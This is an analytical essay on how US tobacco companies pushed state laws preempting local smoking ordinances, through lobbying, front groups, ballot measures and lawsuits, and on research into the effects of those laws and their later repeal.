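Bible's letter of 13 December 1994 to George Pataki, the governor-elect of New York, is a good summary of the case Philip Morris made to politicians (document 2046988148). Bible argued that a statewide standard would stop counties from competing with one another for business and tourism, and would keep New York from losing customers to New Jersey and Connecticut. He also warned that New York City's new ordinance would damage the city's economy. Philip Morris used a different argument in 2001 in Ames, Iowa, where it paid for a lawsuit by restaurants against a smoking ordinance. Its spokesman said the company believed in "business owner choice".

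Inside Philip Morris, executives discussed how smoking bans would affect sales. In a 1994 document numbered 2044333814, Merlo reasoned that if people could not smoke at work, in shops, in restaurants and in other public places, "they are going to smoke less", and sales would fall faster. Another Philip Morris outline from that year, numbered 2045655906 and summarised in SourceWatch's *Philip Morris preemptive strategies*, lists a 20% quit rate among the effects of American workplace bans. Walls predicted in her draft that fewer chances to smoke would have "an adverse impact on our bottom line", according to the extract in State of Oklahoma's *Quotes from Internal Tobacco Industry Documents*.

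Walls also gave up on the economic argument that Bible would make to Pataki five months later. She wrote that the public did not believe it, which was not surprising because "our dire predictions in the past rarely came true" (SourceWatch, *Philip Morris on the truth about the economics of smoking bans*). Events in two cities support her admission. The Michigan Restaurant Association, which took money from Philip Morris, cited Mesa, Arizona, as evidence that smoking restrictions hurt business, but tax data showed that Mesa's restaurant sales rose after its ordinance. According to White and colleagues, New York City's restaurants and hotels boomed in the years after 1994. The national economy was also expanding, however, so the boom proves little about smoking rules.

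The companies had a selfish motive for seeking one statewide rule, but their argument for it had some merit. Restaurant owners near a county line had reason to fear that smokers would drive to the next county, and a statewide rule would remove that fear. A strict state law would have done this as well as a weak one, but the companies did not ask for a strict one. Bible proposed statewide preemption in the same letter in which he asked for New York City's ordinance to be weakened.

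The clearest evidence comes from Mississippi, which had no statewide smoking law. An undated Tobacco Institute plan, numbered TIMS0025665 and quoted in SourceWatch's *Pro-active proposal Mississippi Smoking Restriction Local Preemption Objective*, called for finding sponsors to introduce one that included smokers' rights, and for a "controlled hearing scenario". The Institute wanted a state law mainly because it could include a preemption clause. A desire for weak rules explains the plan much better than a desire for uniform ones.

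### Lobbying, amendments and front groups

Crosbie and Schmidt (2020), in *Preemption in Tobacco Control*, reviewed the research and government reports on the subject and grouped the industry's methods into four types: lobbying key policymakers, inserting preemption into other bills, working through front groups, and making legal threats. Most campaigns combined several.

The lobbying in New York is documented in unusual detail. Bible wrote his letter the day after an evening meeting with Pataki, and two days after the letter, a $25,000 cheque from Philip Morris went into an inaugural account that Pataki had not disclosed. On 19 December a company lobbyist circulated a preemption plan for the state. In April 1995 Scott Wexler, who ran a restaurant and tavern association, asked the Tobacco Institute for between $307,400 and $419,900 to seek a state law that would override local smoking rules.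 In May Joseph Bruno, the majority leader of the state Senate, visited Philip Morris's headquarters, and Merlo wrote afterwards that the company "took great comfort" in Bruno's message. On 12 June the Senate rules committee, which Bruno controlled, introduced a bill to preempt all local laws on the sale, distribution, use or display of tobacco.

The sequence does not prove that the cheque or the visit led to the bill, though it looks damning. Companies give money to politicians who already agree with them, and Bruno may have needed no persuading. The bill failed. Health groups found out about it, accused Philip Morris of illegal lobbying and won.

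Siegel and colleagues called bills of this breadth "superpreemption" because they would end all local control over tobacco. They also described a less visible method, in which the industry amended genuine tobacco control bills to add a preemption clause. The federal Synar Amendment gave the industry many opportunities to do this. It required states that wanted federal grants for treating drug and alcohol abuse to restrict tobacco sales to people aged 18 and over and carry out random inspections of shops. Legislatures across the country therefore had to consider bills on selling cigarettes to minors, and few members wanted to vote against one. According to *Preemptive State Tobacco Control Laws* (1999), published in MMWR, a bulletin from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 76% of state laws preempting local rules on minors' access had taken effect between July 1993 and July 1996.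 This timing fits Siegel and colleagues' account.

Minnesota was one of the states where the method failed. In 1995 legislators introduced a bill to license cigarette retailers, check whether they sold to minors and fine those that did. The industry promoted rival bills that also dealt with sales to minors, through clerk training and compliance checks, but limited local licensing and preempted local ordinances. The Minnesota Coalition of Responsible Retailers, which presented itself as an association of local shopkeepers, supported the industry's bills. Its lawyer, Thomas Briant, was also working for the Tobacco Institute and individual manufacturers.

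On 25 February 1996, two days before the House was due to vote, staff at a non-smokers' group found an envelope under their office door. It held what appeared to be a status report from Briant to the Institute and the major companies. State representative Matt Entenza read it aloud on the House floor, and after a long argument the House removed the preemption clause. The sponsors then withdrew the bill.

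When the legislature took up the subject again in 1997, one member of the health coalition thought a compromise with the retailers was possible. The others refused, and the state passed a strong law on sales to minors that did not include preemption. The disagreement shows why a preemption clause in a health bill is so effective. It makes health groups choose between a modest statewide gain now and the local powers that might produce larger gains later. Crosbie and Schmidt list division among health groups as one of the main harms of preemption.

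Front groups let the tobacco companies hide their involvement, which mattered because their name had become a liability. A Tobacco Institute lobbyist, Ron Saldana, admitted in 1986 that he lost "all credibility" as soon as people learned who employed him. In 1993 the Los Angeles Hospitality Coalition tried to force a referendum to overturn the city's ban on smoking in restaurants. The tobacco industry supplied $206,195 (98%) of the $211,144 the coalition raised for the effort. The attempt failed after the city clerk rejected some of the signatures and an appeal court backed the clerk.

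### Proposition 188

California was the hardest case for the industry, because so many of its cities had acted and a 1988 tobacco tax, Proposition 99, paid for anti-smoking work. In November 1992, Pruett wrote to Malmgren about ways to pass a preemptive state law and hold off the health groups (Pruett 1992, *Local California Activities, 1993*). On 12 January 1994, Merlo (1994) sent Bible a memo on how to achieve "state-wide preemption" with accommodation for smokers. She proposed suing San Francisco, creating a "flurry of legislative activity" at state and local level, and putting an initiative on the ballot.

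The initiative became Proposition 188 on the November 1994 ballot. It would have created a statewide smoking law that overrode stricter local ordinances. The National Smokers Alliance, which the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller had set up for Philip Morris the year before, supported it. Voters who knew nothing about the sponsors could see the measure as a new restriction on smoking, but it would have loosened the rules in cities with strong ordinances. Voters rejected it by a wide margin.

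The industry did win a public vote in Colorado the same month. A poll there in the spring of 1993 had found 72% support for raising the cigarette tax by 50 cents a pack. The industry's committee spent $5.5 million on the campaign, and its allies filed complaints and lawsuits that accused health officials of misusing public money. Voters rejected the tax by 60% to 40%. Persuading people to reject a tax is easier than persuading them to pass a law written by the tobacco industry, and the companies did better in statehouses, where they could get a preemption clause into someone else's bill.

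### Lawsuits against towns

The fourth method was to sue or threaten to sue. Nixon, Mahmoud and Glantz, in *Tobacco industry litigation to deter local public health ordinances*, studied 28 American communities that faced legal challenges to their tobacco ordinances between 1987 and 2003. The plaintiffs were usually restaurants, shops or vending machine companies, and in 15 cases the researchers found conclusive proof of links to the tobacco industry.

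The best example of a successful threat is Puyallup, Washington, a town of 27,000 people. In August 1994 its council voted four to three to ban smoking in restaurants, though not in bars. All seven members had originally supported the ordinance, but R.J. Reynolds persuaded three to change their minds. In November one of Seattle's largest law firms sued the town on behalf of nine restaurant owners, and R.J. Reynolds paid for the suit. The owners argued that Washington's smoking law prevented towns from passing stricter rules. The city attorney found nothing in state rules to support this, and the council still believed its ordinance was legal. But it expected years of appeals it could not afford, and no health organisation had offered money. In December it repealed the ordinance by six votes to one. It also promised to pay the other side's legal fees if it ever passed another ordinance that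 broke the state law.

Nixon and colleagues think Puyallup's council overestimated the cost of litigation. Marquette, Michigan, took a similar case to the state's supreme court for $80,000. Preemption suits depend on the meaning of statutes, so neither side has to spend much on evidence. Still, Puyallup's retreat discouraged other towns in Washington, and the state's attorney general declined to give a formal opinion on whether they could act.

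Towns that defended their ordinances in court usually won. Courts upheld 14 of the 28 ordinances and overturned nine. Four towns amended or rescinded theirs to avoid a suit, and one case was still pending in September 2003. Nixon and colleagues conclude that the industry lost or dropped 16 of 27 cases, about 60%. That count seems to include two ordinances that towns weakened only slightly. The industry never won by arguing that an ordinance violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

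The researchers selected cases they considered typical and left out disputes over advertising and the powers of health boards. They could also easily have missed towns that dropped a draft ordinance after a warning letter, although this was the industry's cheapest way to win. Something like this happened in Minnesota. Preston, a town of 1,500, restricted cigarette advertising in shops in 1994, and R.J. Reynolds helped a shop owner sue. While the case was pending, the Stillwater city council set aside a similar proposal. Preston lost because federal law preempted its rule, and Stillwater never adopted its proposal.

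Preemption was also the most successful argument, used by the plaintiffs in seven of the nine cases that towns lost. Judges were most likely to side with the industry when state law expressly preempted local rules, but implied preemption sometimes succeeded too. Michigan's 1978 smoking law capped the share of seats that a restaurant could reserve for smokers. Marquette banned all smoking in restaurants in 1997, but the courts held that the state law gave owners a right to a smoking section that no city could remove. The rest of Marquette's ordinance, covering workplaces and other public places, survived because nobody had challenged it.

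The Ames case ended the same way. Iowa's attorney general had advised that cities could act, and a trial judge agreed, but in 2003 the state's supreme court found that the law on designated smoking areas overrode the ordinance. In both states, legislators had written a modest rule to protect non-smokers, and years later a court treated it as the limit on what cities could require.

A clear court victory for one town could influence others as much as a defeat. East Brunswick, New Jersey, banned cigarette vending machines in 1990 and defended the ban through three levels of court with help from its part-time town attorney, who charged a reduced rate. The state's supreme court upheld the ban in March 1994. New Jersey towns passed 19 ordinances on smoking or on sales to minors in the year before the ruling and 153 in the year after. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, since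 local ordinances were multiplying across the country, but the national trend alone is unlikely to explain an eightfold rise in one year.

### How many states passed preemptive laws

Published totals range from 17 states to 31, largely because researchers counted different things.

| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish's 1995 speech | States with preemptive smoking laws | 17 |
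| Siegel and colleagues | States where the industry had advanced laws preempting local tobacco rules | 29 |
| MMWR | States that enacted a preemptive law on smoking, sales to minors or marketing, 1982 to 1996 | 31 |
| MMWR | States preempting local smoking rules in workplaces or restaurants, late 1998 | 18 |
| Crosbie and Schmidt | State laws preempting local smoke-free rules, including those since repealed | 25 |

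The gap between 29 and 31 is probably due to the dates of the two counts. Siegel and colleagues counted 26 preemption bills in the 1996 legislative sessions, and the two that passed would account for the difference. The match may be a coincidence, because a state that passed a bill in 1996 could already have had a preemptive law on another subject. Many states had more than one such law. MMWR lists 18 states that preempted local rules on smoking, 21 on sales to minors and 17 on marketing, which adds up to 56, far more than 31.

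The total of 25 covers only smoking rules, but over a longer period. Corporate Accountability's *Big Tobacco set public health back decades by pitting states against cities* (2020), a campaign group's summary of Crosbie and Schmidt's study, gives seven laws between 1986 and 1991, ten in the next five years, and seven between 1997 and 2008, which add up to 24. One law from before 1986 would bring the total to 25 and the number passed by 1996 to 18, the same as MMWR's figure.

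Accounts differ on when the first such law appeared, probably for a similar reason. MMWR starts with New Jersey in 1982, but that law applied only to health-care facilities and health practitioners' offices. A count of laws on workplaces or restaurants would leave it out and start later, and some accounts give 1985.

By any of these counts, the campaign was most successful in the first half of the 1990s. States passed about two preemptive smoking laws a year from 1992 to 1996, compared with roughly one a year before that and one every two years afterwards. The decline had begun by the 1996 sessions, when health groups had learned to look for preemption clauses and 17 of the 19 states that considered preemption bills rejected them.

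The companies also had to protect existing preemption laws. Philip Morris's objectives for Oklahoma in 1995 included defeating any repeal of the state's preemption laws on smoking and marketing, according to SourceWatch's *1995 Philip Morris review of legislative objectives in Oklahoma*. *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*, a study of counties in Tennessee, reports that over 31 states had some form of tobacco preemption at its peak in the 1990s and that 23 did in March 2018. But the number of states that barred local governments from setting a higher minimum age for buying tobacco rose from 19 before 2015 to 26 by 2022, according to Dobbs, Chadwick and colleagues (2023) in *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US*. Over the same years, many states were raising their own minimum age to 21.

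## What preemption did to local law-making

Tobacco executives sought preemption because they expected it to stop towns from passing ordinances. States with preemption did have fewer local smoking laws. It is less clear how much of the gap preemption caused, because towns in some of those states might have done little anyway.

### Counting ordinances

*The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) made the first national comparison, based on conditions on 31 December 2001, when 18 states preempted local smoking rules in government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants. Half of those laws had been in force for 11 years or more. No state yet had a comprehensive smoke-free law, so strong protection had to come from a city, a county or an employer.

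The 18 states with preemption averaged 34.8 local ordinances restricting smoking, compared with 80.8 in the other states and the District of Columbia. The number varied so much from state to state that this difference was not statistically significant. California had 706 ordinances and Massachusetts 471, together about 44% of the total in the group without preemption. Excluding those two states lowers that group's average to about 48. North Carolina had 193 despite preemption, and the other 17 states with preemption averaged about 25. Ten of the 33 jurisdictions without preemption had fewer than ten ordinances, as did six of the 18 with it.

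The comparison also depends on how researchers classify California. Mowery and colleagues counted it as a state without preemption, but *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the states that preempted local workplace rules throughout the study period, 1999 to 2021. With California in the preempted group, those states average about 70 ordinances and the rest about 61, which reverses the gap. The raw count is therefore weak evidence, even though the original gap runs in the direction most people would expect.

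A count of ordinances also doesn't show how strong they were or whether they were enforced. Mowery and colleagues included any ordinance that restricted smoking in at least one public place or workplace, so a rule for a single kind of building counted as much as a ban in every bar and office. Florida's older local restrictions stayed on the books after the state preempted them, but nobody enforced them.

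*An Association Between State Laws Limiting Local Control and Community Smoke-Free Indoor Air* (Azagba, Ebling and colleagues, 2024) avoided part of this problem by counting only rules that made a type of venue completely smoke-free. After adjusting for cities' social and demographic make-up, it found that as of 2023 the odds that a city had such a rule for workplaces, restaurants, bars or gaming venues were 0.07 times as high in states with preemption as in states without it. For example, if half the cities in states without preemption had such a rule, about 7% of cities in states with preemption would have one.

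The gap is very large, but the study covers only one point in time, and part of the result is nearly true by definition, since a law that forbids strict local rules will leave few of them. A city without its own rule may also be covered by a strict state law. The study shows that the bans were legally effective, but it cannot show what the cities would have done without them.

### Before and after repeal

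Chakraborty and colleagues came closer to answering that question by following states over time. They combined the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's records of state preemption laws with the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation's database of local ordinances. Eighteen states had preempted local rules on workplace smoking at some point between 1999 and 2021. For those states, the researchers estimated how many counties gained a new local law each year with and without preemption, allowing each state its own baseline and adjusting for time.

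Under preemption, about 0.37 fewer counties per state gained a workplace smoking law each year (P = 0.002), or roughly one fewer every 2.7 years. The P value is the probability of a result at least this strong if preemption made no difference, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. For restaurant and bar laws, the estimate was 0.36 fewer counties (P = 0.008). When the researchers used the share of a state's counties instead of the number, the P value for workplace laws was slightly above the 0.05 threshold (P = 0.064).

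All 18 states had preemption at some time, so the model has no comparison group of states that never had it. Eleven kept it for the whole period, so any evidence of change within a state comes from the other seven. These are listed below with Mississippi, which the researchers analysed separately because its ban covered only government office buildings.

| State | Ban in force during 1999–2021 | Localities passing workplace smoking laws during the ban | Localities passing them after repeal |
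|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 1999–2005 | 2 | 27 |
| Louisiana | 1999–2006 | 6 | 15 |
| New Jersey | 1999–2006 | 3 | 1 |
| Iowa | 1999–2008 | 0 | 2 |
| Montana | 2005–2009 | 0 | 2 |
| Nevada | 1999–2006 | 0 | 0 |
| Rhode Island | 2005–2006 | 0 | 0 |
| Mississippi (government offices only) | 2000–2007 | 13 | 55 |

The clearest case is Illinois, where localities passed about 0.3 smoke-free workplace laws a year under preemption and 1.7 a year after its repeal. Another 30 localities passed smoke-free laws for restaurants and bars, starting around the time of repeal.

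Local law-making also increased in Mississippi after repeal, from about 1.6 laws a year to 3.9, and the number of restaurant and bar laws rose from 13 to 60. Repeal cannot explain most of this increase, because the state had never barred its towns from regulating restaurants or private offices. Growing public support for smoke-free rules is a likelier cause, and it probably explains some of the rise in Illinois too.

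Whether the pattern holds outside Illinois depends on an unresolved discrepancy in the paper's Louisiana data. If the table is right, the other six states passed about 0.22 laws per state per year under preemption and 0.24 after it, which is no real difference. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Chakraborty and colleagues write that all 21 of Louisiana's localities acted after repeal, which would make the rates 0.07 and 0.31.

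Mowery and colleagues report that several states lifted preemption as part of a statewide smoke-free law. Towns covered by a strong state law had less reason to write their own, so a low count of local laws after repeal does not always mean that repeal failed.

### Legislating around the ban

Localities kept passing tobacco laws in many preempted states, usually on subjects the state had left open. Michigan barred localities from regulating smoking in restaurants and bars, but 20 of them passed smoke-free laws for workplaces. Where the state controlled indoor smoking, some cities regulated smoking in parks and at transit stops instead. Of the nine states that preempted local licensing of tobacco sellers throughout the period, eight had localities that passed new licensing laws anyway, mostly on vending machines, e-cigarettes, penalties or extra conditions for shops. Texas had 16, all between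 2014 and 2018.

Massachusetts had preempted local rules on the minimum age for buying tobacco. Brookline got around this by banning sales to anyone born after the year 2000, as Dobbs and colleagues describe. The ban covers more people every year without setting a minimum age.

This local law-making makes preemption look less severe than its critics suggest, but some of it had little effect. Many of the local laws on sales to minors repeated what state law already required. Others punished minors for buying or possessing tobacco without restricting shops. Florida, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Tennessee had workplace preemption from 1999 to 2021, and no locality in those states passed a smoke-free law of any kind during those years.

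Local officials often abandoned or delayed policies when faced with preemption. Rutkow, McGinty and colleagues surveyed mayors and health officials in cities of at least 150,000 people in spring 2018 for *Local Public Health Policymakers' Views on State Preemption* (2019). Among those who answered, 72% of health officials and 60% of mayors had done so. The subjects included tobacco, firearms, the minimum wage and housing, according to the Local Solutions Support Center, which tracks preemption.

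Only 28% of the mayors and 32% of the health officials responded, and people who had lost a fight with their state were probably more eager to reply. The survey also combined abandoned policies with delayed ones, which may have passed later. Still, it suggests that preemption stops proposals that never appear in databases of local laws. Mowery and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that some towns in preempted states passed smoking restrictions because nobody had noticed that state law might forbid them.

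### Workers and smokers

Mowery and colleagues examined whether people were worse off without local ordinances, using a Census Bureau survey from 2001 and 2002 with a 64% response rate. In states without preemption, 72.4% of indoor workers reported a completely smoke-free workplace, compared with 69.1% in states with it. The researchers scored each state by how many kinds of place its preemption law covered and how long it had been in force. After they adjusted for region, cigarette taxes, spending on tobacco control, the strength of state smoking laws and respondents' characteristics, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.06). It was also small, probably because many employers banned smoking without any law requiring them to.

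The only clearly significant result concerned smokers' opinions. The survey asked whether smoking should be allowed in six kinds of place, including restaurants, bars and shopping malls, and the researchers counted anyone who favoured a complete ban in at least four as a supporter of smoke-free rules. Among current smokers, 44.1% were supporters in states without preemption and 35.6% in states with it (P = 0.02). Support among people who had never smoked was higher in both groups of states, at 77.8% without preemption and 72.6% with it, and the difference was not significant.

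Mowery and colleagues suggest that smokers come to accept smoke-free rules by debating them locally and then living under them, and that states prevent this change of mind when they block local ordinances. Studies of places that adopted smoke-free laws find that support rises afterwards, especially among smokers. But causation could also run the other way, because legislators may be more willing to preempt local smoking rules where smokers already resent them. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish the two explanations, as Mowery and colleagues acknowledge.

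Oregon offered a better comparison because it had towns both with and without smoke-free bars. Seven Oregon localities passed smoke-free workplace laws in 2000 and 2001. The state then barred localities from restricting smoking in bars and certain other venues, but let stricter ordinances already in force stand. For *The impact of clean indoor air exemptions and preemption policies* (2007), Stark, Rohde and colleagues collected urine from 84 nonsmoking bar and restaurant workers before and after a shift and measured its NNAL, which the body produces from a lung carcinogen found only in tobacco. Thirty-two of the workers were in communities that prohibited smoking in bars and restaurants, and 52 were in communities that allowed it.

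The exposed workers were more likely to have detectable NNAL (P = 0.005) and had higher average levels (P < 0.001). A review, *Recent Contributions of Air- and Biomarkers to the Control of Secondhand Smoke*, reports that after a shift, the exposed workers' average NNAL was twice that of the protected workers, and their odds of having a detectable amount were almost six times as high. Each hour of exposure added about 6%.

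Because carcinogen levels rose with hours worked, the difference is hard to attribute to smoke at home or to the kind of person who takes a job in a health-conscious town. But the study mainly shows that workers breathe in carcinogens when customers smoke, which few people outside the industry doubted by 2007. It does not show that the unprotected towns would have passed ordinances if Oregon had let them. Some surely would have, since two localities acted after preemption ended, but nobody knows how many.

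Jamie Chriqui, Ce Shang and colleagues studied whether preemption also made smokers less likely to quit. Their results are available mainly in a two-page fact sheet, *How State Preemption of Local Smokefree Air Laws Adversely Impacts Quitting* (2016). It reports that full preemption, a ban on every kind of local smoke-free ordinance, made young smokers 7% less likely to quit and adults 2% less likely to try. It estimates that, in total, 33,623 fewer young people had ever quit and 138,510 fewer adults had tried in the past year.

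A conference abstract, *State preemption of smoke-free air laws are inhibiting adolescent and adult quitting* (2014), appears to describe the same research in more detail. The research used three national surveys covering roughly 1991 to 2011 and compared each state with itself over time to control for lasting differences between states, such as a tradition of growing tobacco. The abstract reports reductions of 1.7% in quitting among young people and 1% in attempts to quit among adults. These figures are probably percentage points, while the fact sheet's are probably relative changes. The two sets of figures match if about a quarter of young smokers had quit and half of adult smokers had tried to.

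The survey results are inconsistent. In one adult survey, preemption was associated with fewer attempts to quit but no difference in having quit. In the other, it was associated with a 2.5% drop in quitting and only a 0.4% drop in attempts. Among young people, it affected quitting but not attempts. If preemption discouraged smokers from quitting, these effects would probably be more consistent. The estimates also rest on very few cases, since only six states had full preemption in 2012. The effect is most likely small, though it could still mean many people in a country with tens of millions of smokers.

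Local laws may also have prevented deaths that these studies did not measure. AJMC (2026), a health-care news outlet, reports research on 38 counties that made workplaces, restaurants and bars entirely smoke-free between 2007 and 2018. Over the following 12 years, fewer people in those counties died of cardiovascular disease than the researchers projected from 103 counties without such laws. The study did not examine preemption, but it suggests that more people could die in counties whose states forbid them to pass such laws.

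### How city laws reach the state legislature

Preemption can affect state law too, because states often copy their cities. In *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), the political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden tested whether antismoking laws spread from cities to states. City laws could make a state law more likely, which they called a snowball effect, or less likely, which they called a pressure valve effect. A snowball effect might occur because legislators can see that a rule works, or because firms with branches in several cities begin to prefer one standard. A pressure valve effect occurs when the people who care most about smoking win local laws and stop lobbying the state.

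Shipan and Volden found that the effect of city laws on state action depended on state politics. City laws tended to push the state towards acting where health groups were strong and where the legislature was professional, with longer sessions, better pay and more staff. Where legislators had little time or help, city laws were more likely to relieve the pressure on them to act.

The effect of preemption should therefore vary between states. Where city laws tend to lead to a state law, banning them also reduces the chance of one. Where city laws instead relieve the pressure for a state law, a ban might have the opposite effect, because people who cannot get an ordinance at home have to take their complaint to the legislature, which could then pass a law covering every town.

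There is little sign that this happened with smoking. *The Consequences of Preemption on Population Health* (Pomeranz, 2020) discusses research by Kang and colleagues, which found that 12 states preempted local smoke-free laws and only four of them had enacted a statewide one. Pomeranz argues that preemption in the other eight was a form of deregulation. Lobbying may explain why the pressure did not build, since towns that wanted smoke-free laws had to take their case to the legislature, where the tobacco companies had the most influence.

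Local laws also produce evidence. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Better Tobacco Control Policy Starts Locally* (2022) points out that they let researchers collect economic data and test the industry's claim that restaurants and bars will lose customers. *The Economic Impact of Smoke-Free Laws on Restaurants and Bars* did this using local smoke-free laws in 216 communities across eight states that had no statewide law. It found no significant effect on restaurants and bars in seven of the states, and a 1% rise in restaurant employment in the eighth, West Virginia. It concluded that statewide laws were unlikely to hurt restaurants and bars in those states either.

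In two of the eight states, Kentucky and South Carolina, many people thought state statutes preempted local smoking laws until state courts ruled that they did not. If the courts had ruled the other way, those states would have had far less local evidence, and the industry's prediction would have been harder to disprove.

### Whether preemption was the cause

In 2019 Tony Yang, who later worked on Chakraborty and colleagues' study, still described the empirical evidence on preemption's effects as limited (GW Nursing, *RWJF Funds Study on State Laws Discouraging Tobacco Control Measures*, 2019). The effects are hard to measure mainly because states chose whether to preempt, and those that did already differed from those that did not.

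*Population, demographic and socioeconomic characteristics associated with state preemption laws* (Pagán, Silver and colleagues, 2025) compared the 50 states using data for 2009 to 2018. It repeatedly split them into groups by whichever characteristic best separated those with preemption from those without. For tobacco, the best predictor was population size, followed by racial and ethnic make-up. The adult smoking rate and the lung cancer death rate did not help to separate the groups. That is mildly reassuring, because a higher smoking rate is the most obvious alternative explanation for weak local action. But most tobacco preemption laws were already more than a decade old by 2009, so the data cannot show what the states were like when they passed them.

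The effects of preemption can be hard to separate from those of local attitudes, as in Tennessee. Researchers working on a health plan for eight eastern counties in 2015 and 2016 consulted 222 people from 91 organisations. Participants raised preemption as a barrier without being asked about it, according to *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*, but they attributed the area's high tobacco use mainly to a culture built on growing it. In 2015 Tennessee partly restored the powers of its large cities and counties, yet Chakraborty and colleagues found no local smoke-free law there by the end of 2021.

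Better evidence that preemption itself kept towns from passing laws comes from places where its legal force changed suddenly or began on a known date. North Carolina gave its localities a period to pass smoking ordinances before preemption took effect, and it ended up with the fourth-highest total in the country, behind California, Massachusetts and Texas. Massachusetts set a deadline for local rules on the minimum age for buying tobacco, and by then 230 of its 351 municipalities, with about 90% of the population, had raised the age. Ordinances also surged in New Jersey after the East Brunswick ruling.

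A state's culture does not change in a year, so it cannot explain increases like New Jersey's. Faced with a deadline, however, some towns may have hurried through ordinances they would otherwise have passed later, and others may have acted only because they were about to lose the right. North Carolina's total also includes weak ordinances. Even so, these cases show that many towns wanted to legislate and that the law determined whether they did. The snapshots cannot establish this, though the Illinois figures are consistent with it.

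How much preemption affected local law-making remains uncertain. The effect was probably large in states where towns were already acting to restrict smoking, and close to zero where few councils wanted to. An average over all preempted states hides this difference.

### Places that local action misses

One weakness of local law-making is that some places do much more of it than others. States and localities had been raising the minimum age for buying tobacco one by one before Congress raised it to 21 for the whole country in December 2019. Chakraborty and colleagues summarise research finding that the state and local laws were less likely to cover counties with higher poverty rates and larger Black populations, and more likely to cover counties with more college graduates.

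California shows the same bias. Its 1994 workplace smoking law had 16 loopholes, and over the next 24 years localities closed an average of six. Urban, populous localities with higher incomes and a greater percentage of White residents were more likely to close them, and these disparities began to shrink only in 2015 or 2016. Poorer towns might have had the same legal power as richer ones but fewer lawyers and staff, and less organised support. A uniform rule can cover people whose councils would never have acted.

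This is a strong argument for state and national rules, but a weaker one for ceilings. The poorer counties benefited because the federal age limit applied to them, and a floor would have protected them equally well while letting other places go further. But states often combined a higher age limit with a ceiling. Dobbs and colleagues found that 40 states had raised their own age to 21 by October 2022. Seven of them introduced or expanded preemption in doing so, and none removed it. Texas replaced a savings clause for local rules with a ban on them. Altria, the largest American tobacco company, supported bills of this kind.

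Enforcement also varied between states after the federal change, so a uniform age on paper did not mean equal protection.

Limiting local power can sometimes help disadvantaged people. ChangeLab Solutions' *Consequences of Preemption for Public Health & Equity* (2020) notes that a state can use preemption to stop local governments from hindering health equity. Colorado did something similar when it raised its tobacco age. It removed the state's penalties for underage buyers, put the legal duty on shops, and restricted local laws aimed at buyers. Dobbs and colleagues think this protects health, because penalties for young buyers fall disproportionately on the groups that tobacco companies target.

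It is unclear whether preemption itself affects Black Americans more than others. CityHealth (2025), which rates cities' health policies, cites the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as reporting that the states with the highest proportion of Black residents have stronger tobacco preemption laws. But in part of their analysis, Pagán and colleagues found that states with fewer Black residents were more likely to preempt. The first finding concerns how strong the laws are, while the second concerns whether a state has one at all.

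Uniform rules can also become outdated. California's 1994 law was among the strongest of its time. Years later, Hopkins and Hallett listed 20 large cities that still had no comprehensive smoke-free law. Ten were in states that preempted local rules, and six were in California. They attributed the California cases to the age of the state law, which no longer met current standards. Some of the cities' own laws had the same problem.

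## How long preemption lasts

A preemption law normally stays in force until a legislature repeals it, a court interprets it more narrowly than expected, or it expires. Crosbie and Schmidt found in *Preemption in Tobacco Control* that by 2020 states had fully repealed ten of their 25 laws preempting local smoke-free rules, after an average of 11 years. Corporate Accountability says this average is counted from enactment.

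The real duration is longer, because the average covers only the ten laws that ended. Leaving out the other 15 is like estimating how long a group of people will live from the ages of those who have already died. Corporate Accountability's dates allow a rough correction. States passed seven of the laws between 1997 and 2008 and, as far as the dates show, the rest by 1996. Suppose all seven later laws were among the 15 survivors, which makes the survivors as young as possible. By the end of 2019 those seven had each lasted at least 11 years and the other eight at least 23. The 25 laws had then been in force for an average of at least

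(10 × 11 + 7 × 11 + 8 × 23) ÷ 25 ≈ 15 years,

and 15 of them were still running.

The 11-year figure also reflects when health groups campaigned, because the repeals came close together. The number of states that preempted local smoking rules in government offices, private workplaces or restaurants fell from 19 at the end of 2004 to 12 at the end of 2009, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *State Preemption of Local Smoke-Free Laws in Government Work Sites*. The decline then stopped, and in 2022 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation counted 13 states with such laws.

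Other kinds of tobacco preemption barely changed even during the burst. CDC's *State Preemption of Local Tobacco Control Policies* reports that the number of states barring local limits on tobacco advertising was 18 in both 2000 and 2010. The number barring local rules on young people's access to tobacco rose from 21 to 22. The federal health department, HHS, has set a target of no states with any tobacco preemption, but its *Eliminate policies in states, territories, and DC that preempt local tobacco control* gives a total of 31 for both 2018 and 2023.

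### How states ended it

Delaware was the first state whose legislature repealed a ban on local smoking rules. Its 1994 clean indoor air law covered offices and shops but not restaurants and bars, as Governor Ruth Ann Minner said in *Smoking Ban Bill* (2002). The replacement she signed on 31 May 2002 covered restaurants, bars and casinos. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delaware, Florida Move to Restrict Smoking* (2002) attributes the new law to the state's death rate from tobacco-related cancer, the third highest in the country.

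Opponents tried to weaken the law within a year, but the state Senate defeated their bill 14 to 7, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Delaware Senate Rejects Bill to Weaken Public's Right to Breathe Clean Air* (2003). The repeal dealt only with smoking, however, and Chakraborty and colleagues record that in 2021 Delaware still barred its localities from regulating young people's access to tobacco.

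Most later repeals also came as part of a statewide smoking law. Seven legislatures rescinded preemption in at least one setting between 2005 and 2009, and six of them (Iowa, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Jersey, North Carolina and Oregon) did so in the same act that restricted smoking statewide. Illinois passed a separate repeal. Bundling probably makes repeal easier, as it helped the industry pass preemption.

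New Jersey and Louisiana wrote into their laws that communities could pass stricter rules than the state's. Iowa and Oregon only removed the old preemptive wording, so lawyers had to infer that communities were free to act.

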